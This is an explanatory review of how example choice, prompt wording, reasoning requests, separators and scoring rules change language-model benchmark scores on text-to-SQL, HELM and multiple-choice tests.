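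An, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Based Few-Shot Selection for In-Context Learning*, matched examples to the test question by the operations their queries need. They first described by hand the operations needed for 16 questions, such as joining two tables and counting distinct values. GPT-3.5 then wrote similar descriptions for the test question and for every question in the labelled pool. An embedding model compared these descriptions, and the four closest examples went into the prompt, with the best match nearest the test question.

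The table shows results for one of OpenAI's 2022–23 models on Spider (a text-to-SQL benchmark), BIRD, and the word-substitution part of COGS (a synthetic test of new combinations). The last row is a reference point that no real user could reach, because its method selects examples by their similarity to the correct answer.

| Basis for choosing examples | Spider | BIRD | COGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.9 | 35.7 | 59.1 |
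| Similar wording | 73.0 | 38.3 | 78.5 |
| Similar operations | 76.8 | 38.9 | 93.8 |
| Similar correct answer | 79.5 | 40.8 | 96.9 |

GPT-4 showed the same pattern on Spider. It scored 76.1% with random examples, 76.7% with similarly worded examples and 81.3% with examples that used similar operations. Averaging over several rewritten descriptions raised the score to 82.7%. Similar wording barely helped because Spider's test questions concern databases that do not appear in the example pool, so the model could not copy table names from a question on the same topic. One older model did worse with similarly worded examples than with random ones, scoring 67.6% against 72.2%.

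On BIRD, choosing examples by matching operations beat choosing them by similar wording by only 0.6 points. Even choosing them using the correct answer scored only five points higher than choosing at random. BIRD's questions often depend on facts about a particular database, which an example from another database can't supply.

The method needs only 16 descriptions and kept most of its advantage with four, but for Spider it drew on a pool of 7,000 labelled queries. The main comparison also lacks a zero-shot condition, so it shows how much selection matters among few-shot prompts but not how much the examples themselves contributed.

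### Known parts in new combinations

Suppose a prompt shows how to book a meeting with a named person and how to look up someone's manager. The test request is to book a meeting with a colleague's manager. The model has seen both parts but must combine them itself. Researchers call this compositional generalisation.

Hosseini, Vani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Compositional Generalization Gap of In-Context Learning*, measured how much accuracy models lose on such items. They used datasets divided into two portions whose queries combine operations in different ways. Examples came either from the same portion as the test item or from the other one. The team tested each portion in both roles, which keeps a difference in difficulty between the portions from looking like a failure to generalise. They then calculated

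$$\text{relative gap} = \frac{A_{\text{same}} - A_{\text{other}}}{A_{\text{same}}}$$

where *A* is average accuracy. A model that scores 40% with examples from the same portion and 30% with examples from the other has a relative gap of 25%.

On GeoQuery, larger models had a smaller gap in each of four model families. Going from one example to ten narrowed the gap for OpenAI's Codex models on GeoQuery and on CFQ, a set of questions about a knowledge base, but widened it on SCAN, where models translate commands such as "walk thrice" into actions.

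The relative gap is a ratio, so models with very different accuracy can have similar gaps. The two Codex models had similar gaps on SCAN, but on new combinations the larger one scored 16% and the smaller one 2%. Every other model scored below 1% on both SCAN and CFQ. The scores also depended on unusual help, since Hosseini and colleagues chose examples that covered the words in the question and the symbols in the correct answer. With ten examples, the prompt contained all the necessary parts, so missing parts did not cause the remaining errors.

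The gap in the SMCalFlow results, calculated with the same formula, also depends on the prompt. With the original language and no description, GPT-3.5 fell from 42.9 to 7.3, a relative gap of 83%. With Python and the full description, it fell from 69.2 to 66.7, a gap of 4%. The model and the underlying examples were the same. Most of the apparent inability to combine known parts came from an unfamiliar language and from operations that did not appear in the prompt.

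### Zero-shot scores on Spider and BIRD

A zero-shot text-to-SQL prompt already resembles the best condition in the Python experiments, because SQL is a common language and the schema describes the domain. How well models do depends on the database. Spider's 200 databases have fairly simple tables, while BIRD's 95 databases are larger and contain messy real data. BIRD also supplies short notes of background knowledge, such as which code marks state special schools.

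Ahmed, Ahasan and colleagues (2025), in *BAPPA*, tested 24 open models zero-shot, asking those that were not reasoning models to think step by step. The table gives execution accuracy on BIRD's 500-question Mini-Dev set and Spider's development set:

| Model | BIRD | Spider |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.4 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 49.6 | 75.3 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning model) | 47.6 | 63.0 |
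| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.6 | 58.3 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 22.2 | 36.9 |

DeepSeek-V3's score of 51.5% on Spider with three examples looks odd beside these results. The much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder 7B reached 68.4% with no examples. Su and colleagues concluded that few-shot prompting is no substitute for fine-tuning when questions are harder, since their fine-tuned 8B models all scored at least 76%. But DeepSeek-V3 answered 96.6% of the easy questions correctly, about as many as the fine-tuned models, and only 53.2% of the medium ones. Su and colleagues used different test questions from Ahmed and colleagues, but a weakness in the prompt seems a more likely explanation for the low score than a lack of ability.

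Stronger models do better on BIRD. The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* lists 70.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, 72.8% for GPT-5.5 at very high reasoning effort, and 80.0% for Gemini-SQL2, a dedicated system Google built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Comparing these figures with those in the table requires care because BIRD's parts differ in difficulty. For example, the trained model in *LuthorSQL* (2026) scored 59.4% on the development questions and 68.0% on the hidden test questions.

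BIRD's early leaderboard gives a rough idea of how much examples help. DAIL-SQL, a method that selects relevant examples for each question, scored 57.4% on the hidden test set with GPT-4, while GPT-4's own entry scored 54.9%. This 2.5-point difference is much smaller than the gains of 38 to 63 points from retrieved examples in Arabic tagging. SQL's rules are public and widely used, so the model has fewer unfamiliar conventions to learn from examples.

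### What information, tools and voting add

Notes containing background knowledge made a much larger difference than those examples. The project page for BIRD, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, lists ChatGPT at 26.8% on the hidden test set without the notes and 39.3% with them. Adding chain of thought to the prompt with notes raised the score by less than one percentage point.

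Wang and colleagues built a multi-step system around GPT-4o and measured each addition on BIRD's development set. Their baseline already included retrieved examples and chain of thought:

| Cumulative set-up | One query | Vote over nine queries |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.67 | 60.04 |
| Plus selecting relevant columns | 66.56 | 68.83 |
| Plus detailed column descriptions | 69.36 | 71.12 |
| Plus running and correcting queries | 71.05 | 72.87 |
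| Plus rules about functions and output | 72.03 | 74.45 |

To select columns, GPT-4o writes a draft query, and the system keeps the columns in the draft along with others that have similar contents. During this step, the system also gives the model relevant values from the database. The detailed descriptions add facts such as a column's range, its usual format and which other columns duplicate it.

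The full system with voting scored 15.8 points above the single-query baseline. About two-thirds of this gain, 10.7 points, came from giving the model better information about the database. Running partial queries and correcting them added 1.7 points, rules about functions and output added 1.0, and voting over nine queries added 2.4. The order in which the steps were added favours the early ones, because later steps could correct only the errors that remained. Still, a user who can't run queries or pay for nine attempts could get most of the improvement from the better information alone. Preparing that information takes extra model calls and access to the data.

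Extra steps can also make results worse. Ahmed and colleagues had three copies of a model criticise one another's queries for three rounds while a fourth acted as judge. Gemma 3 27B barely changed on BIRD, from 52.4% to 52.6%, but CodeLlama 34B fell from 22.2% to 3.4%. Gemma did better, reaching 56.4%, when reasoning models wrote plans for it to follow.

When a system combines several kinds of help, its final score can't show which of them mattered. *Integrating Reasoning and Generalization in Text-to-SQL via Self-Enhanced Fine-Tuning* (Lyu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 53.4% on BIRD and 79.6% on Spider for a system that combines training, retrieved examples and error correction. Gemma 3 27B scored within about a point of both figures zero-shot, although it was tested on a smaller set of BIRD questions.

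Google Cloud says it entered BIRD's single-model track, which excludes systems with several components, for this reason. It argues that retrieved examples and schema preprocessing can raise accuracy, so a test without them better reflects the model itself. That makes sense for comparing models as foundations for other systems, but a company with its own database will usually add the descriptions and examples, and needs to know the score with them.

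### Training and corrected answer keys

The strongest results come from training models specifically for SQL. Thinking Machines, which sells the training service used, worked with a corrected version of the BIRD Mini-Dev benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 scored in the mid-80s, and the best existing multi-step system, running on GPT-5.2, scored about 83%. Kimi-K2.6, an open model, reached 91.4% with a single answer per question after reinforcement learning, in which a program ran its queries and rewarded correct results.

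Taking the majority result from 16 attempts raised the score by only 1.6 points, to 92.97%, so most of the lead over the other systems must come from the trained model. The human score is 92.96%, but it comes from BIRD's original questions and answer key, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. The training also let the model query the database over up to five turns, so even a single answer could involve tool use.

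*Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) reports that an earlier version of this work gained 8.2 to 13.9 points by training on expert-corrected questions instead of the original ones, with the same algorithm. Changes to the rewards also helped, partly by penalising the model when it skipped the background notes. In a pilot analysis, 24.2% of failures came from ignoring information in the prompt. For example, a note might define "sodium-free" as exactly zero sodium, but the model would use a threshold of five. Similarly, Blevins and colleagues found that their model gave words their usual grammatical labels despite examples that used different ones.

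Errors in BIRD's answer key make all scores on the original version harder to interpret. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports annotation errors in 52.8% of the Mini-Dev questions. One question asked about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the key used a column that also counted kindergarten. Jin and colleagues then corrected 100 development questions and retested 16 systems. One of them, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. The system itself had not changed, but its gain from the corrected key was larger than GPT-4o's gain from all of Wang and colleagues' additions.

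### Logical formulas with minimal reasoning

Some semantic parsers produce formulas for logical inference instead of queries. In *A Theorem-Proving-Based Evaluation of Neural Semantic Parsing*, Funakura, Kim and Mineshima (2025) had models translate English sentences into first-order logic. For "There is no biker jumping in the air", the correct formula means that no biker is the subject of a jumping event that takes place in the air. An automated theorem prover checked whether the model's formula and the reference formula each followed from the other. This test is stricter than measuring overlap but, unlike exact match, ignores harmless differences such as the order of conditions.

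Funakura and colleagues fine-tuned T5-Base, a much older and smaller model than GPT-5, on 2,392 sentences. It got 68.9% of the formulas right, while GPT-5 got 51.4%. They concluded that prompting reliably produces well-formed formulas but captures meaning less accurately than training does. GPT-5 also did worse as formulas became more complex.

The prompt contained five random examples and some basic notation rules, and the team set GPT-5's reasoning effort to minimal. They tested the prompted models on only one of two formula styles, citing API costs. They give no reason for the minimal effort, though cost is a plausible one. Extra reasoning might help most with complex formulas, which require the model to keep track of several people, objects and events at once. The 51.4% therefore applies to GPT-5 with very little reasoning, and the study can't show how much of its trouble with complex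 sentences would remain at a higher setting.

More reasoning would not fix every error, because an automatic parser produced the answer key and some of its formulas are peculiar. For "A man and a woman are sitting comfortably on the bench", the key has two bench variables, one for the man and one for the woman. A formula that puts them on the same bench is arguably the better reading, but it fails the test because the key's formula does not imply it. T5-Base could learn this pattern from thousands of sentences, whereas GPT-5 had to infer it from five that might not include a similar case. Funakura and colleagues could have retrieved relevant examples from the same training set. Repeating the test on a few hundred sentences, with retrieved examples and at two levels of reasoning effort, would show how much of the 17.5-point gap comes from these settings.

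## Re-running a public leaderboard with better prompts

The GPT-5 test on logical formulas used a single prompt. Aali and colleagues tested six models with five prompts each on seven benchmarks from HELM, Stanford's public leaderboard. Each model's best prompt beat HELM's plain zero-shot prompt by an average of six points, and the models' ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. Nearly all the gain came from letting the models write out their reasoning, while including examples in the prompt added very little.

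### Five prompts for each model

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, the reasoning model o3-mini and a small open model, Qwen3 4B. Three of the benchmarks were general: MMLU-Pro (ten-option questions on many subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The other four were medical. In MedCalc-Bench, the model calculates a clinical value, such as a risk score, from a patient note. In Medec, it decides whether a medical text contains an error. HeadQA and MedBullets consist of exam questions. All seven benchmarks have short answers and, unlike parsing or entity labelling, almost no annotation scheme that examples could convey.

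The five prompts built on one another:

- **HELM baseline:** HELM's instruction, with no examples and no request for reasoning.
- **Restructured:** the same instruction in a template that names the input and output fields.
- **Chain of thought:** the same template with a field for reasoning before the answer.
- **Searched examples:** chain of thought plus up to three examples found by an automatic search.
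- **Searched instructions and examples:** the same, but the search also rewrites the instruction.

The team ran its own baseline with a plain prompt where HELM's public leaderboard had used examples, chain of thought or another version of the model. The gains therefore measure how much lower models score with a plain prompt, which may differ from the error in HELM's published scores.

### How the optimisers search for a prompt

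The last two prompts came from DSPy, a software library in which a developer specifies a task's inputs and outputs and an optimiser tunes the prompt. The simpler optimiser searches only for examples, in two stages. It first runs the model on labelled training items and keeps the ones the model answers correctly, along with the model's reasoning and answers, as candidate examples. If the answer to a mathematics problem is 18, for instance, the optimiser keeps an attempt that reaches 18 and discards one that reaches 20. Nobody has to write the reasoning by hand, but the optimiser can also keep faulty reasoning that reached the right answer by luck.

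In the second stage, the optimiser draws random sets of candidates, puts each set into the prompt and scores it on validation items, which are labelled items kept apart from the training items. The highest-scoring set goes into the final prompt, which stays the same for every test item.

The other optimiser, MIPROv2, also searches for an instruction. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, introduced the original version, MIPRO. The version that Aali and colleagues used works as follows:

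1. It collects sets of candidate examples in the same way as the simpler optimiser.
2. A language model proposes several instructions after reading a summary of the dataset, some examples and the results of earlier attempts.
3. The optimiser tries one combination of instruction and examples on a small batch of validation items and records the score.
4. It uses the scores so far to choose the next combination, and repeats.
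5. At intervals, it tests the leading combinations on all the validation items. The best of these becomes the final prompt.

For step 4, the optimiser divides past trials into a high-scoring group and the rest. It estimates how likely a combination *v* is to appear in each group, and tries the combination that maximises

$$\frac{\ell(v)}{g(v)}$$

where *ℓ* describes the high-scoring trials and *g* the others. This concentrates the search on choices that have done well, so the optimiser doesn't have to test every combination.

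The resulting instructions can be melodramatic. One for MedCalc-Bench is set in a busy emergency room and includes the warning that "the patient's life may depend on your accuracy".

### Reasoning mattered more than examples

Averaged over all six models and seven benchmarks, accuracy was 60.5% with the HELM baseline, 61.4% with the restructured prompt, 66.2% with chain of thought and 66.3% with the optimised prompts. Of the 5.8-point gain, 0.9 came from the new template, 4.8 from asking for reasoning, and 0.1 from searching for examples and instructions.

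The averages for the four proprietary models show which of them benefited:

| Prompt | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM baseline | 64.8 | 61.4 | 61.0 | 70.9 |
| Restructured | 65.1 | 61.7 | 59.7 | 73.2 |
| Chain of thought | 69.4 | 66.2 | 65.7 | 72.7 |
| Searched examples | 69.3 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 73.1 |
| Searched instructions and examples | 69.8 | 66.2 | 65.3 | 73.1 |

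Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o gained four to six points when the template asked for reasoning. The reasoning model o3-mini, which reasons before answering whether or not the prompt asks it to, lost half a point. It scored highest with the restructured prompt, 2.3 points above the baseline. On GPQA, the new template alone raised o3-mini's score from 57.6% to 66.6%. The study doesn't establish why, but a template that names the answer field may make the answer easier for the scoring program to find.

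Qwen3 4B gained the most, at 12.6 points. With its best prompt, it matched the baseline scores of several much larger models, but those baselines used untuned prompts.

A separate experiment on MedCalc-Bench isolated the effect of reasoning by running three prompts (HELM's and the two optimised ones) with and without chain of thought, leaving the instructions and examples unchanged. With reasoning, Qwen3 4B's average score rose from 8.7% to 21.7%, and GPT-4o's from 19.9% to 26.8%. Reasoning also made the choice of prompt matter less. The standard deviation across the three prompts fell from 3.5 points to 1.0 for Qwen3 and from 1.0 to 0.2 for GPT-4o. Three prompts are very few for estimating a spread, but the difference in the averages is large.

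Adding examples changed the average score very little, but it changed scores on individual benchmarks more. Adding examples chosen by search to chain of thought raised GPT-4o's score from 67.6% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro and lowered it from 52.5% to 49.3% on GPQA, though both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues had found examples much more useful. They tuned seven programs that ran on Llama 3 8B, some of which called the model several times in sequence. MIPRO beat the other optimisers on five of the seven, by up to 13 points, and the largest gains often depended on finding good examples. Instructions mattered more when a task had conditional rules. Examples of an unfamiliar sequence of steps help a small model more than three more exam questions help GPT-4o.

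Aali and colleagues also tested only prompts with at most three examples, the same ones for every test item, whereas the large gains in Arabic tagging came from ten examples retrieved separately for each sentence. DSPy can also retrieve examples when the model is run, using an optimiser listed on its documentation page *BootstrapFewShot family*. So the near-zero effect of examples here applies to a few fixed examples on question-answering benchmarks, and doesn't conflict with the results for parsing and entity labelling.

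Chain of thought also used few extra tokens. The template and reasoning field added 164 tokens to each prompt, compared with about 1,700 to 1,800 for the optimised prompts. Each optimisation run cost less than $10. These figures exclude the reasoning the model must write for every item, but the team capped outputs at under 200 tokens.

HELM originally used simple prompts to encourage models that don't need "model-specific incantations". That is a good argument against ranking models with a prompt elaborately tuned for each one, but a weak argument against chain-of-thought prompting, because every model can use the same short template.

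### What changed in the rankings

A prompt that forbids or discourages written reasoning puts ordinary models at a disadvantage against reasoning models. On MedCalc-Bench with the HELM baseline, o3-mini scored 34.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 21.0%. That 13-point gap disappeared when each model used its best prompt. Claude then scored 35.3% and o3-mini 34.7%, a difference of six questions out of 1,000, which means little.

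On GSM8K, GPT-4o went from three points behind Gemini to more than six ahead (90.7% against 84.2%). On MMLU-Pro, o3-mini led Claude by 0.8 points at baseline and trailed by 2.2 with the best prompts, but this change is much less certain because the 95% confidence intervals for the individual scores extend 2.5 to 3 points in each direction. Counting changed rankings gives large and uncertain changes equal weight, so "five of seven" overstates how much the comparison between models changed.

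The headline figures also depend on which models the team included. An earlier version of the study by Aali and colleagues, from November 2025, covered only the four proprietary models. It reported an average gain of four points and changed rankings on three benchmarks. The gain is larger in the latest version mostly because it adds open models, which improved more with better prompts.

### Picking the best prompt on the test

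The six-point figure has a slight upward bias. The optimisers never saw the test items, but Aali and colleagues identified each model's best prompt by comparing the five final scores on the test. Every test score is partly luck, and choosing the highest favours prompts that were lucky. In symbols, if $\hat{s}_k$ is the measured score of prompt *k*, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k \hat{s}_k\big] \;\ge\; \max_k \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{s}_k\big]$$

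The left side is what an evaluator reports on average, and the right side is the true score of the best prompt.

Suppose five prompts would each score 60% in the long run. This version of GPQA has 446 questions, so chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. If the five scores were independent, the highest would average 62.7%, and the evaluator would report a gain of 2.7 points even though no prompt was better. The real bias is smaller because all the prompts face the same questions, and an easy set raises every score. The gain also can't be negative, since HELM's own prompt is one of the five.

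Averaging over seven benchmarks reduces the noise, so the bias in the overall figure is probably a few tenths of a point. The best of the five prompts averaged 66.6%, only 0.4 points above chain of thought, and luck could explain all of that difference. The 5.7-point gain from the baseline to chain of thought is more reliable because it doesn't depend on picking the highest-scoring prompt. Rankings on single benchmarks are more vulnerable to noise because each uses far fewer questions.

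Choosing the winner on the validation items would have removed the bias, and the team already had these for the optimisers.

### Labelled data hidden in a prompt

Even when the prompt is chosen on separate data, a score may overstate what a model can learn from a few examples. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) argued in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that many reported few-shot scores depend on far more labelled data than the prompt contains. If a researcher compares twenty prompts on a thousand labelled items and reports the best one with five examples, the result depends on 1,005 labelled items. Perez and colleagues call this tuned few-shot learning. In true few-shot learning, the researcher has only the five examples and must also use them to choose the prompt.

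They measured the difference on LAMA, a test of factual recall with 41 relations, such as a person's place of birth. For each relation, nine models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families had five examples and an average of 12 candidate prompts. One way of choosing between prompts was cross-validation, which hides one of the five examples, puts the other four in the prompt and checks how much probability the model gives to the hidden answer. After repeating this for each example, it picks the prompt with the best overall result.

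Prompts chosen in this way scored five to seven points below the best ones, recovering only 20–40% of the difference between an average prompt and the best. For the largest GPT-3 model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% by chance. Across the models, the chosen prompt had about a 27% chance of scoring some 13 points below average. Increasing the number of examples to 40 brought no clear improvement in the smaller models tested. The true gap to the best prompt is probably somewhat narrower, because Perez and colleagues identified the best prompt by its accuracy on the test items, which introduces the same upward bias.

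The objection applies to zero-shot tests too. Perez and colleagues point out that the developers of CLIP, an image-recognition model, tuned its prompts and label names on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images before reporting its zero-shot accuracy. Tuning the prompts alone added about five points. The team behind the 2023 multiple-choice prompts for relation extraction also used labelled data, but to a much lesser extent, piloting the prompts on 250 items.

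The usual safeguard is to tune prompts on different data from the data used to test them. Aali and colleagues by default used 90% of each benchmark's training portion to collect examples and 10% to compare prompts, then scored the finished prompts on a separate test set. This prevents an optimiser from fitting the test items, so the score is a fair estimate of how well the prompt will work on similar items.

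But keeping the test items separate from the search doesn't reduce the number of labels the search used. Someone with a new task and five labelled items couldn't have run it. Perez and colleagues therefore recommend counting validation items as part of the data, and comparing tuned prompts with supervised systems that learn from the same total. The training and test items also usually come from the same source, so a search can pick up patterns in one benchmark that would not help on another.

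This objection applies to little of the gain in the HELM results. Chain of thought produced nearly all of it without labels from these benchmarks, and only the last tenth of a point depended on the labelled training data.

### Scoring many prompts

An evaluator can test many prompts and report how the scores vary, instead of searching for one good prompt. Mizrahi and colleagues did this for instructions, using 39 tasks, 20 models and, on two of the benchmarks, around 200 paraphrases per task. The ranking of the models often depended on the paraphrase. In 15 of 25 tasks, they found two paraphrases whose rankings disagreed more than they agreed. On one task, the model T0pp came first with one paraphrase and ninth with another.

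Besides the maximum and the average, they proposed a combined score for applications that need a model to do well under a good prompt and to tolerate poor ones:

$$\text{combined} = \text{max} \times \big(1 - (\text{max} - \text{average})\big)$$

The model that reached 0.74 on the rhyming task with its best instruction but averaged 0.17 would get 0.74 × 0.43, or about 0.32. Like the best HELM prompt's score, the 0.74 is subject to selection bias, and the bias is probably larger here because the team tested each of the many paraphrases on only 100 items.

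Running every prompt on every item is expensive. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) reduced the cost with a method from educational testing. They treat each prompt as a student and each test item as an examination question. A prompt has a strength θ, an item has a difficulty β, and the probability of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

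The evaluator runs a small sample of prompt-item pairs, spread evenly across prompts and items, then fits the formula to the results to estimate θ and β. These estimates are used to predict the outcomes of the remaining pairs. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, this method gave accurate estimates for 100 prompts with only as many evaluations as running two prompts in full.

The result is a distribution of scores instead of a single number. Maia Polo and colleagues interpret the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th as a low-end result for a user who knows little about prompting. The 95th percentile is less sensitive to one lucky score than the maximum is.

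These percentiles describe only the prompts in the pool. If every prompt asks for an immediate answer in slightly different words, even the best one won't show what a model can do when it writes out its reasoning. In the HELM experiments, a pool of paraphrases could easily have missed the change that mattered most. Evaluators have to vary the kind of prompt as well as its wording.

Reporting a distribution also makes it harder to win by choosing a favourable prompt. *One prompt is not enough* simulated such choices for six embedding models. A model that used its best prompts while the others kept their defaults could move up the ranking, and one rose from fifth to third. If the others used their worst prompts instead, any of the six could come first. The paper calls selectively reporting a favourable prompt "prompt hacking" and notes that it can be unintentional, since a developer may publish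 the prompt that worked best during development.

*DSPy* (2023), the paper that introduced the software, suggests making model comparisons on GSM8K more precise by specifying the program and optimisation method used. This makes the test reproducible, though a reader can't tell from one result how much another method would change it.

### How often the winning prompt changes

Evaluators who want a single best prompt assume that the prompt that wins on one sample of items will win on another. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, tested this with 20 zero-shot prompts, three small open models and two benchmarks. They ranked the prompts on five random samples of 50, 100 or 200 items and compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 means that two samples put the prompts in exactly the same order:

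| Model | Benchmark | Correlation, 50 items | Correlation, 200 items | Different winners in five samples of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | 0.67 | 0.88 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | MMLU | 0.28 | 0.60 | 5 |
| Phi-3 mini | GSM8K | 0.76 | 0.91 | 3 |
| Phi-3 mini | MMLU | 0.48 | 0.82 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.67 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU | 0.56 | 0.86 | 4 |

Larger samples made the overall order of the prompts more stable but didn't settle which was best. For Qwen on MMLU, the rankings from five 200-item samples agreed well, yet four different prompts came first. Du and colleagues explain that the poor prompts consistently ranked low, while the good ones scored so close together that small fluctuations changed their order.

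If several prompts are almost equally good, picking the wrong one lowers the score only slightly. A rough estimate of how well a model can do may therefore be dependable even when it is unclear which prompt is best. That uncertainty matters more for claims that a particular wording is superior. It may also help explain why MIPROv2 gained so little over plain chain of thought, since MIPROv2 had to choose between similar prompts using small batches of validation items.

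Du and colleagues proposed a more cautious selection rule. Instead of taking the prompt with the highest average score across samples, it subtracts a penalty for variability:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \bar{s} - z\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{K}}$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is a prompt's average score, *σ* is its standard deviation across *K* samples, and *z* sets the size of the penalty. They conclude that the rule makes selection more robust when scores are noisy. The rule helped most for Qwen on GSM8K with 50 items, where accuracy on the held-out samples rose from 22.8% to 31.2%. But across all 18 combinations of model, benchmark and sample size, the rule raised average accuracy in six, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in eight. With only five samples for each combination, this is weak evidence that the penalty selects better prompts.

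## Output format, scoring rules and what counts as a right answer

In the HELM experiments, a template that only named the prompt's input and output fields raised o3-mini's GPQA score by nine points. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) had already measured large effects from changes this superficial in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. Across 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they varied only the punctuation, spacing, capitalisation and list numbering of few-shot prompts. For example, they might change "Passage:" to "PASSAGE:" while keeping the examples and their order the same. On one task, LLaMA-2-13B's scores differed by 76 points between two formats that a person would treat as equivalent.

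The typical gap was much smaller, with a median of 7.5 points between the best and worst of ten random formats for each task. Some of that gap is chance, since the highest and lowest of ten noisy scores would differ even if the formats were equally good. But gaps remained with larger models, more examples and instruction tuning, and changing the format sometimes changed which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2 13B or 70B led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in a different format 14% of the time.

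### Comparing probabilities or reading the answer

Sclar and colleagues got their main results without having the models write anything. Their program gave the model a question, looked up the probability of each permitted answer as the next piece of text, and recorded the most probable one. For a question with four lettered options, the recorded answer is

$$\hat{a} = \underset{a \in \{A, B, C, D\}}{\arg\max}\; P(a \mid \text{prompt})$$

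The alternative is generation scoring. The model writes a reply, and a program extracts the chosen option, usually by searching for a pattern such as a capital letter after the word "answer".

Both methods can mark a capable model wrong. Suppose a model would reply "The correct answer is B". Its most probable first word is "The", and the four letters each get little probability, perhaps 1.2% for A and 1.0% for B. Probability scoring compares only the letters, so it records A. Generation scoring records B if the program searches the whole reply, but no answer if the program accepts only a single letter. Probability scoring also gives the model no chance to reason before it answers. When Sclar and colleagues scored generated answers by whether they began with the right text, the gaps between formats were even larger.

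An evaluator who compares probabilities must also decide whether to list the answer options in the prompt. A cloze prompt omits them, and the program compares the probabilities of the full answer texts. *FIN-bench-v2* (Kytöniemi, Piha and colleagues, 2025), a set of Finnish benchmarks, provides both versions because base models typically do better with cloze prompts, while models trained to follow instructions benefit from seeing the options.

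### One character between examples

Few-shot prompts need something to separate one example from the next. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 separators, including a line break, a comma and a question mark, and left everything else in the prompt unchanged. The table gives the difference in points between each model's best and worst separator on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge):

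| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | – | – |

By choosing the separator, Su and colleagues could put any of the three smaller models first on MMLU.

GPT-4o's figure is the least reliable. OpenAI's interface did not supply the probabilities, so the team used generation scoring. The team also wrote its own search pattern after the standard one failed to read the replies correctly. GPT-4o scored between 65% and 79% with 27 of the 30 separators, but only 33.0% with the question mark. If the new pattern missed some of the replies that followed a question mark, part of this drop is a scoring error and does not reflect GPT-4o's knowledge.

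The evidence that the prompt itself caused confusion is stronger for the open models. When Su and colleagues added a line naming the separator, Llama 3.1 8B's average on CommonsenseQA rose from 29.9% to 57.8%, and the 70B model's from 52.2% to 77.8%. The scoring method was the same, so the models had probably had trouble identifying where one example ended and the next began. Even with the extra line, the 70B model's MMLU scores ranged from 64.2% to 80.6% depending on the separator.

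The largest gaps in the table overstate the risk in an ordinary test, because few evaluators would separate examples with a question mark. Line breaks are the usual choice, and they were among the best separators for most of the models. But a zero-shot prompt has no examples to separate, so a bad separator lowers only the few-shot score and can make examples look useless. On a set of bank customers' queries whose labels the team had replaced with codes, Llama 3.1 8B scored 20% or 80%, depending on whether a space or a line break separated the examples.

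### Five scores for one benchmark

The most detailed evidence on scoring rules comes from *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026), an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks. It tested ten models with each benchmark's original procedure and then a standardised one. On RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 multiple-choice questions, Gemma-4 31B got 86.6% when scored on answer probabilities and 45.7% when scored on generated answers. Qwen3.6 35B showed the opposite pattern, with 59.2% on probabilities and 85.9% on generated answers.

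The first three columns of scores below come from the same replies. The last comes from new replies, which the models wrote under standardised prompts and settings and another language model judged. It averages the benchmark's five parts:

| Model | Reply is exactly the answer | Reply begins with the answer | Pattern search | Probability | Standardised, with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7 | 90.7 | 90.2 | – | 90.1 |
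| Qwen3.6 35B | 86.6 | 86.6 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 87.3 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 2.1 | 45.6 | 45.7 | 86.6 | 86.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.3 | 85.8 | 85.1 | 84.8 | 85.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25.5 | 26.7 | 84.7 |
| Primus-Merged 8B | 0.3 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 73.8 | 75.1 |

Gemma and Qwen scored almost the same in the standardised test, although generation scoring had put them 40 points apart and probability scoring had put them 27 points apart in the opposite order. GPT-OSS is an even clearer case of a capable model being marked wrong. Pattern search and probability scoring both scored it close to the 25% expected from guessing, but it answered 84.7% correctly in the standardised test. Agreement between two scoring methods therefore does not guarantee that either is right.

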